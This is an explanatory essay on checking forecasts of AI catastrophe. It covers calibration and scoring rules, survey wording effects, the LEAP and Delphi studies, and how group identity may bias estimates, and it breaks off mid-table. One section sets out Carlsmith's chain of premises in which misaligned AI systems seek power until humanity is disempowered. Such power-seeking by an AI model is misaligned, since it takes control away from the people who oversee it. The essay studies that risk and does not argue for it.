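# Checking whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are calibrated, and whether group identity distorts them

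## What these forecasts say and why they are hard to check

A forecast of AI catastrophe is a probability that artificial intelligence will bring about a disaster for humanity as a whole. Researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and members of the public have given probabilities ranging from a fraction of one percent to near certainty. Two kinds of disaster come up most often. An AI-caused catastrophe is an event directly caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the people alive. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, so in principle it could happen without mass death. A person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is informally called their p(doom). However, Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some speakers use the term to mean literal extinction, while others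 mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on the social network X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's team for alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about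 future AI that improves itself, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026).

Other researchers sided with Hubinger. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. The engineer Jake Gold (2026) objected to the number itself. He argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people at AI companies should stop publishing such figures, because nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a track record of predicting one. Some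 people who publish such estimates are nearly as critical of them. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, gave a range of 10% to 20% in August 2026 and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

Hubinger's figure was not unusual among AI researchers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites similar estimates from prominent figures over several years, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, describes a 2022 survey in which AI Impacts put the question to machine-learning researchers. Much lower estimates also have well-known backers. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the danger in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The typical superforecaster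 (a generalist with a measured record of high accuracy) in effect dismissed it too, in a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. At the other extreme, Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes an AI safety researcher on what could happen within a year.

| Forecaster | Date | Outcome | Horizon | Probability | Source |
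| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | undated | p(doom), not spelled out | none | 99.99% | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none | 25% | Axios |
| Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researcher | November 2026 | misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | 1 year | "maybe 20%" | Wennerberg |
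| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | p(doom), not spelled out | none | 10–20% | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | over 10% | Axios |
| Machine-learning researchers (median) | 2022 | extinction or a similarly severe outcome | none reported | 5% | Nolan |
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | extinction caused by AI | by 2100 | 0.38% | Forecasting Research Institute |
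| Yann LeCun | October 2026 | human extinction | none | "zero concerns" | Forlini |

Most of these figures cannot be ranked against one another. Shlegeris's 20% includes wars and bioweapon releases that most people would survive, and a p(doom) without a date could refer to next year or the next millennium. Hubinger and the superforecasters did forecast the same outcome, and Hubinger's number is more than 26 times theirs, for a period about an eighth as long. Four years of rapid AI progress between the two forecasts may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it, since people looking at the same AI systems in the same autumn were still this far apart. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who began reading about the subject in 2026, writes that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position "in some circles" (Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction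 risk from AI?*).

### What it would take for 10% to be right

No single outcome can prove a 10% forecast wrong, because the forecaster thought the event might happen but probably wouldn't. Judging a forecaster therefore requires a set of forecasts.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten happen. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so that the events that do happen get higher probabilities than the events that don't. A forecaster can have either without the other. Take ten days, three of them wet, and three people who forecast rain:

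- Ann says 30% every day. It rains on three days in ten, so Ann is perfectly calibrated. Ann's forecasts are also useless for deciding which day to carry an umbrella.
- Ben says 90% on each of the three wet days and 70% on each of the seven dry ones. Every wet day gets a higher number than every dry day, which is perfect discrimination. But on the seven days when Ben said 70%, it never rained.
- Carla says 60% on five days, three of which turn out wet, and 0% on the other five, which all stay dry. Carla is calibrated and discriminates fairly well.

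Both high and low forecasts of extinction from AI draw criticism that is not evidence by itself. Critics of people who put the chance at 10% or more usually say, in effect, that they are like Ben. They may be right that AI is more dangerous than asteroids or volcanoes and still have all their numbers too high. People who put it at a fraction of a percent are said to resemble Ann, whose habit of staying near the usual frequency works well until something unusual happens.

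A scoring rule turns forecasts and outcomes into a number that depends on calibration and discrimination together. Write p for the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between them:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

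Logarithmic score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

This score is zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. For a set of forecasts one takes the average.

Both rules are proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q) and is smallest when p = q. The expected logarithmic score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, where the expected score is highest. Exaggerating a risk for effect or playing it down to look sensible therefore worsens the expected score under either rule.

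| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| Ben | 0.35 | −0.87 |
| Carla | 0.12 | −0.34 |

Ben comes last despite ranking the days perfectly. With milder forecasts of 60% on the wet days and 40% on the dry ones, Ben would still be badly calibrated but would beat Ann with a Brier score of 0.16, so neither calibration nor ranking always matters more to the score.

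The choice of scoring rule matters a good deal for rare events. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 0.38%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.99, which are both terrible and not far apart, but their logarithmic scores are −2.3 and −5.6. The Brier score can never be worse than 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero, and a forecast of 0% would score minus infinity. If the event does not happen, the lower forecast does only slightly better, scoring 0.00001 against 0.01 on the Brier rule and −0.004 against −0.105 on the logarithmic one.

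### Four obstacles

Ann, Ben and Carla had ten days. Hubinger's forecast concerns one decade, which will happen once. It will end with humans alive or without them, and neither ending is a frequency of one in ten. In the debates over COVID, as Gold notes, epidemiologists could at least look at earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. AI extinction has no earlier cases, and so no agreed base rate, the frequency with which events of some chosen class have happened in the past. One can pick a class, such as new technologies or extinctions of species, but the answer then depends mostly on the choice. Forecasters have trouble even with a tamer question, namely when AI will do most economically valuable work as well as people do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND,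 list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. (A question resolves when its answer becomes known and forecasts on it can be scored.)

These forecasts are also hard to check because the results can take decades to arrive. A weather forecaster learns of a mistake the next morning and can adjust, but most people who make forecasts for 2100 will not live to learn whether they were right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The elusive proxies may be the more serious problem, because slow feedback would matter less if everyone agreed on some early sign, visible in two or three years, that would show who was on the right track.

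Extinction is also unlikely in any single year, even according to people who are very worried about it. A 10% chance over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, so someone who believes that figure sees about a 99% chance that a given year will pass without extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% up to 2100 sees about a 99.995% chance. When the year does pass, both have forecast it almost perfectly, and an observer has learned very little about which of them to believe. This would remain a problem even if history could be run many times, because nearly all the runs would look alike for years.

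Finally, nobody can collect a reward for having predicted extinction. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made forecasting tournaments well known, dealt with vague experts by tying their forecasts to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls this "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is the death of all humans. The incentives are also lopsided. A probability that is far too low will look good in every future where someone survives to check it. A high probability can bring attention, funding or influence now because it is striking, whether or not it is accurate. Harford counts attention among the most common motives for making predictions. The problem is smaller for an AI-caused catastrophe at the 10% threshold, since most of humanity could survive to score the forecasts. It disappears for smaller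 disasters, which is one reason Tetlock and others now have AI systems forecast those as well.

### Whose forecasts get compared

With no outcome to appeal to, people fall back on asking who made the forecast. Four groups come up again and again.

The AI safety community consists of overlapping networks of researchers, funders, forums and organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. It has no membership list or shared creed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no single text unifies it. They are critics of the community, and people in it have criticised their AI company. Members had a practical reason to start forecasting, because many of them choose their work by expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Gowers gives an example of this reasoning in which mathematicians lower the probability of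 extinction by 0.1%, making the expected number of lives saved over eight million. Many in the community also have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, often using explicit numbers. Some in the community, including Hubinger, work at the companies that build the AI systems.

Most machine-learning researchers who have given forecasts of AI catastrophe did so because someone sent them a questionnaire. They know the technology, but the survey's organisers did not select them for skill at forecasting. According to Nolan, the median answer in the 2022 survey was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

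The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, also invited superforecasters to join domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Unlike the experts, the superforecasters had a forecasting record, but it came mostly from short-range questions about politics and economics. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cautions that there is little evidence that this record carries over to AI or to long horizons. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, most of all about AI, and that four months of argument did not materially change either group's forecasts. About 42% of the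 experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing people inside and outside that movement.

The public appears mostly in surveys, as a comparison group with neither special knowledge nor a forecasting record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the public in a 2026 panel gave even a fairly small AI disaster by 2050 a lower probability than experts did, so the public is not simply more frightened than specialists.

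Some critics of the September warning pointed to the social circles of the people behind it. The computer scientist Cal Newport traced the AI companies' pursuit of risky systems to a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Coxon a "card-carrying member" of the doomer party (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Others suspected a sales pitch because Anthropic was about to list its shares, although Coxon said he had left two months before his equity would have vested.

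Peer pressure can affect sceptics too. Newport claims to share his doubts with many computer scientists who have no formal connection to Silicon Valley. When Wennerberg asked at a left-wing technology critic's book talk why campaigners against data centres and campaigners against extinction have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. Someone who wants to stay welcome in that audience has a reason to keep their estimate of the risk low, just as someone whose friends all say 30% has a reason not to say 1%.

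However, members of a group can agree without group identity having distorted their views. Axios points out that staff at AI companies see models before the public does. If they are more worried, that may be because they know more. People may also have taken jobs in AI safety because they were already worried. Nor does membership determine a person's view. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk.

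## Fix the outcome, the date and the wording first

Forecasters disagree partly because they answered different questions. In a 2026 survey, the same panel of experts gave one kind of AI disaster a 62% chance and another between 1% and 5%. A newspaper could honestly report either figure as the experts' forecast of an AI disaster.

### Disasters of different sizes

That survey was the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about two harms. The smaller was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert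 gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The larger was an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid.

The superforecasters gave the smaller event a higher probability than the experts did, so a general belief that AI is harmless probably doesn't explain why the typical superforecaster's extinction forecast was so low in 2022.

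The second study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with their reasons, read each other's responses, and may then revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Each expert rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24, which ranged from loss of privacy to cyberattacks and weapons. For each risk, they divided 100% probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks at least 10% likely to reach that level if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. If governments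 and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

| | LEAP, smaller event | LEAP, catastrophe | MIT Delphi study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked | May–June 2026 | May–June 2026 | late 2025 |
| Outcome | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | over 10% of people die within five years | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm |
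| Deadline | end of 2050 | 2050 | late 2030 |
| Assumption | none stated | slow or rapid AI progress to 2030 | no new measures against AI risks |
| Summary figure | median | median | mean |
| Probability | 62% | 1% (slow), 5% (rapid) | 13% to 22% for each of the five most severe risks |

Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the LEAP catastrophe requires about 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi one. The Delphi financial threshold of $100 billion is lower still, not far beyond what ordinary cybercrime may soon cost one country in a year. Victims of cybercrime reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expects $70 billion for 2031 if AI progress is rapid.

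The Delphi threshold also joins several harms with "or". The University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, told the press that most of the risks carried at least a 10% chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Someone who remembers only the deaths will think the forecast was much more frightening than it was. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They add that the harms may not be equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm behind the scale, including privacy, infrastructure and toxic content, so a risk could reach the top level in many ways.

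The estimates for the 18 separate risks don't determine the chance of at least one catastrophe, which also depends on how the risks are correlated. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the risks overlapped as much as possible, the chance would be no higher than that of the likeliest risk, which was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (abilities such as deception or weapons design). Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they warn against inferring one because the catastrophes are probably correlated. They also call 10% a reference level for comparing risks and say that small changes to the scale could push a risk across it.

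The different thresholds explain most of the gap between the studies, but probably not all of it. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens at all, comes by 2031. A quarter of their 62% gives about a 16% chance of any AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by then, though this figure is rough because it multiplies two medians. Yet the Delphi experts gave over 20% to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, with a deadline about as close and a far higher death toll. Some of the remaining difference could come from intangible harms, which LEAP left out, or from harms too gradual to count as an event. Means also run higher than medians in surveys of this kind, but the Delphi panel may simply have been more worried.

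### What AI has to have done

A question about AI risk also needs a rule for deciding when AI is the cause. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause. AI's typical share of the total was about two-thirds in that scenario and 30% in the slow one. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. For them, a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus and a nuclear war started by a faulty AI warning might both count. Others treated war and disease as separate risks even in a world full of AI. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give different probabilities because they disagree about whether such a war counts as an AI catastrophe.

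The LEAP forecasts also depend on an assumption. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. To get an unconditional forecast, one multiplies the probability of each scenario by the risk within it and adds up the results:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid) + the same product for anything in between

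A forecaster who thinks rapid progress is unlikely can therefore accept the 5% and still have a low overall forecast. LEAP's best-known number for the rapid scenario, 23%, is a forecast of the share of panelists who would later choose that scenario, according to a correction reported in *Introducing LEAP*, so it can't be used here as the scenario's probability. The Delphi figures are also conditional, because they are probabilities of catastrophe if nobody takes new safety measures.

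### Converting between deadlines

Forecasts with different deadlines become comparable if one assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of the event is the same in every year that begins without it having happened. Call that yearly chance h. The chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)ᵀ, so the probability P of the event within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, and in reverse, h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

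A 10% chance over a decade is equivalent to a constant annual chance of h = 1 − 0.9^0.1, or about 1.05%. At that rate, the chance over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 is 1 − 0.9^2.4, or about 22%. Multiplying 10% by 2.4 gives 24%, which is close enough for most purposes, but over a century multiplication gives 100% instead of the correct 65%.

Hubinger's forecast was over 10% for extinction within a decade, and the superforecasters' was 0.38% by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade, so Hubinger's forecast is about 200 times as high as theirs over the same length of time. Without adjusting for the different periods, the ratio would be 26.

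The assumption is convenient and usually false. Hubinger's worry is about future AI, so his yearly chance presumably starts well below 1% and rises. LEAP asked for forecasts at three dates, which makes it possible to check the assumption against what experts said. In the rapid scenario the median expert gave the catastrophe 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100; in the slow one, 0.08%, 1% and 2%. Counting from the middle of 2026 to the end of each year named, these imply the following yearly chances:

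| Period | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

In the rapid scenario, the yearly chance stays level until 2050 and then halves, as if the experts expected the danger to ease once people had lived with very capable AI for a generation. In the slow scenario, it more than doubles after 2030 and then falls back. Extrapolating from the 2030 figures at a constant yearly chance gives 15% by 2100 for the rapid scenario, where the experts gave 10%, and 0.4% by 2050 for the slow one, where they gave 1%. This conversion may produce the whole difference between two forecasts when one is twice the other, though errors of this size hardly matter when the forecasts are 200 times apart.

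### How the wording moves the answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 about the future of AI, using almost the same questions each time. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest of these surveys. The 2023 survey is out of date as a measure of opinion but still useful as an experiment on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that survey, in which each respondent was randomly assigned one of three questions about extinction. In another question, respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

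| Wording in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The outcome of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

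If humanity loses control of AI and dies out, AI advances have caused its extinction. The question about losing control therefore covers only some of the cases in the first question and should have a lower probability, but its median answer was twice as high. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were random samples of the same people, and the gap between their mean answers is too large to be due to chance. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to picture.

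The median doubled, but the answers changed less than that suggests. Most people answer in round numbers, and the share of respondents who gave 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51% across the three versions. A shift of ten percentage points or less took that share past half, which moved the median from one popular round number to the next.

The 100-year deadline changed respondents' answers surprisingly little. They may have thought nearly all the danger lies in this century. Or they may have paid little attention to the deadline, in which case converting their answers to another time horizon would give false precision.

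The last row of the table is also odd. Its question covered extremely bad outcomes in general, with extinction as only one example, and assumed human-level AI would exist, so one would expect higher answers, but the mean was lower. Respondents had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, which may have reminded them how many other things could happen.

These results bear on two criticisms in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that respondents had to assume human-level AI for some questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, objected that the survey included extinction without specifying a mechanism. Both criticisms are fair about how much we can infer from the answers, but they explain the high numbers poorly, because the question that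 assumed human-level AI had the lowest mean and the one that specified a mechanism had the highest median.

Van Erven's complaint about vagueness is stronger when applied to the outcome. "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could cover anything from enslavement to a comfortable life in which people no longer decide much. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability, since some respondents wrote in about other dangers. Headlines that reported the result as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated what the researchers had said.

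Wording can also move forecast dates by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The question format also mattered. Respondents who named the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied it was 34 years away.

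The effect of a small change in a question is hard to separate from other differences between surveys. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) compares its median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome with the 2% that another team got from researchers with a similar question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much larger gap. The organisers of a Harvard event adapted the first AI Impacts question for their audience and got a mean of 50.5% before the event began. They had added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, offered ranges such as 40–60% instead of a blank space, and asked over two years later. Their respondents had also chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and who answers a survey can matter as much as how it is worded. The effect of adding "unimpeded" can't be isolated from these other differences.

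### Percentages, odds and averages

People rarely have to distinguish 1% from 0.001%, and a question that asks for a percentage gives them little help. Ezra Karger and colleagues tested this for their 2023 report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They told a group of college graduates the chances of some rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". These graduates gave probabilities of extinction from AI nearly six orders of magnitude lower than graduates who answered with a percentage, which is roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

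AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that machine-learning researchers are equally easy to sway. If they were, its figures would be nearly useless. A person who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and those answers cannot all be attempts to enter a tiny number. If seeing other small probabilities permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longest about advanced AI should give the lowest answers, but in the 2023 survey their answers were similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher.

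The first two reasons are good ones for the median researcher. The third is weaker, because people who think a lot about AI risk may do so because it worries them. The experiment also has a weakness, because it changed two things at once. The graduates may have learned from the lightning example how to handle small numbers, or they may have inferred from it that a sensible answer has six digits. An example with a 1-in-6 chance, such as the roll of a die, could have raised their estimates instead. Neither format is clearly neutral, so a careful survey would assign formats at random and publish the results for both.

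The choice between mean and median needs the same care. In the first row of the AI Impacts table, the mean is more than three times the median. For example, if ten people answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.4%, almost exactly the survey's figures. If the person who answered 80% had not responded, the mean would have been 9.3% and the median still 5%. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so worried respondents can raise the mean far more than unworried ones can lower it.

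Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The median is the middle researcher's estimate, while the mean also reflects how high the highest estimates are, so a few very worried researchers can dominate it. A sentence such as "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" also hides how much they disagree, since specialists whose estimates range from 0 to 80% hardly share a view. Comparing one survey's mean with another's median, as a hasty reader of the Delphi and LEAP results might, can make surveys that agree appear to differ by a factor of three.

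### Asking for the whole or for the steps

Instead of guessing the probability of a whole catastrophe, a forecaster can break it into steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His six premises cover the period up to 2070 and concern AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power.

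| Premise | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that reliably do what people intend are much harder to build than ones that don't but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the faulty systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
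| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Superforecasters who reviewed the same premises for the forecasting company Good Judgment put the whole chain at around 1%. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, small disagreements about each premise can become a large disagreement about the result. A reader who gives every premise about three quarters of Carlsmith's probability also ends up near 1%. Listing the premises separately helps two people see which one they disagree on and argue about that.

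Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objects that splitting a forecast into a long chain of steps pushes the estimate down, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 98%. If six steps each deserve 90%, the product is 53%, but a cautious person who gives each 80% gets 26%. People also forget to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. A world where the first four steps have happened would be strange and alarming, and the fifth may be much more likely there than it seems today. A chain also follows a single path, so it leaves out disasters that skip a step. Yudkowsky's example was the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast for Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination. Silver divided Trump's route to the nomination into six stages, gave each about 50%, and arrived at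 2%.

One defence of the method is that these mistakes are avoidable. Carlsmith's probabilities are explicitly conditional, and he gave his last premise 95%, so he was at least willing to assign a high probability. A forecaster can check for the bias by merging the six premises into two or three and seeing whether the answer changes, or by also estimating the probability of a chain of steps by which humanity stays in control. If the probabilities of the two chains add up to much less than 100%, at least one of them is too low.

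Asking for a single number has its own biases, and some ways of dividing a question raise the answer. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that when people judge the separate ways something could happen, their probabilities tend to add up to more than the probability they give the event as a whole. The Delphi study asked about 24 separate risks, which may have raised the overall impression of danger, just as Carlsmith's six hurdles may have lowered it. When comparing the two, it would help to know what probability the same people give the risk as a whole.

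### A checklist for the question

Before comparing two forecasts of AI catastrophe, or asking for a new one, check the following:

- The outcome has a number in it, such as a death toll, and it is clear whether slow harms count or only a single event.
- There is a rule for when AI is the cause, including cases where people use AI as a weapon or where AI makes a war more likely.
- The period has a first and a last day. "By 2030" could mean the start of that year or the end, which is a large difference when only four years remain.
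- Any assumption is stated, for instance about the speed of AI progress or about new safety laws.
- The answer format allows for very small probabilities, and any examples shown to respondents are published with the results.
- The result comes with its median, its mean, its spread and the date on which people answered.
- Somebody has decided in advance who will judge the outcome and what to do in borderline cases.

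A question's wording can decide whether a forecast counts as correct, even when everyone agrees on the facts. LEAP's ninth wave also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order did not count under the institute's rules because the models had already been released.

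## Work out how much the outcomes could ever show

Even if everyone agrees on a question's wording, deadline and judge, the outcome may be almost no help in deciding which forecaster to believe. Anyone can calculate in advance how much it will help.

### What a quiet decade is worth

Dora gives an AI-caused catastrophe a 10% chance per decade, and Emil gives it 0.1%. One compares them with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one forecaster gave to what actually happened, divided by the probability that the other gave to it. If a decade passes without a catastrophe, the ratio in Emil's favour is

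0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11

An observer multiplies their earlier odds by this number. Someone who started at even odds between Dora and Emil should now be at 1.11 to 1 in Emil's favour, so the chance that Emil is right rises from 50% to 53%. Each further quiet decade multiplies the odds by 1.11, so ten-to-one evidence for Emil takes ln 10 / ln 1.11, or about 22 quiet decades. A catastrophe would shift the odds by a factor of 0.1/0.001, or 100, in Dora's favour, which is enough to cancel 44 quiet decades.

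ChatGPT came out four years ago. On Dora's forecast, the chance of getting through four years without a catastrophe was about 96%, and on Emil's it was 99.96%, which gives a ratio of 1.04. Dora also expected that AI wouldn't have killed everyone by now, so the fact that it hasn't is only weak evidence against her forecast. If Dora, like Hubinger, is mainly worried about future systems, the ratio for the years before those systems exist is almost exactly 1.

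Survival does count against people who said doom was nearly certain by a date that has passed. If someone said in 2023 that extinction by the end of 2025 was 95% likely, the likelihood ratio against them is about 1/0.05, or 20 to 1. For 99% it is 100 to 1. They may reply that only the date was wrong, which is reasonable the first time. If they then give 95% for the next two years and humanity survives again, the combined ratio is 400 to 1. Yampolskiy's 99.99% had no date, so survival can't count against it.

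### How many questions separate 1% from 10%

One could score people on many unlikely events instead of waiting for one catastrophe. If an event has true probability q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the forecast, so the penalty for being wrong about the probability is (p − q)². If the true probability is 1%, someone who says 10% does worse than someone who says 1% by an average of 0.09², or 0.0081, per question.

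That lead is small next to the noise. The 1% forecaster gains 0.0099 on every question where nothing happens and loses 0.1701 whenever the event occurs. These two results are 0.18 apart, twice the distance between the forecasts, so the lead on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.18 × √(q(1 − q)). The average over n independent questions has a standard error √n times smaller. For the expected lead to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, the number of questions must be

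n = 16q(1 − q) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts and q is whichever of them is right. The same method works for the logarithmic score, with its own average and standard deviation.

| Forecasts | True rate | Questions needed, Brier | Questions needed, logarithmic |
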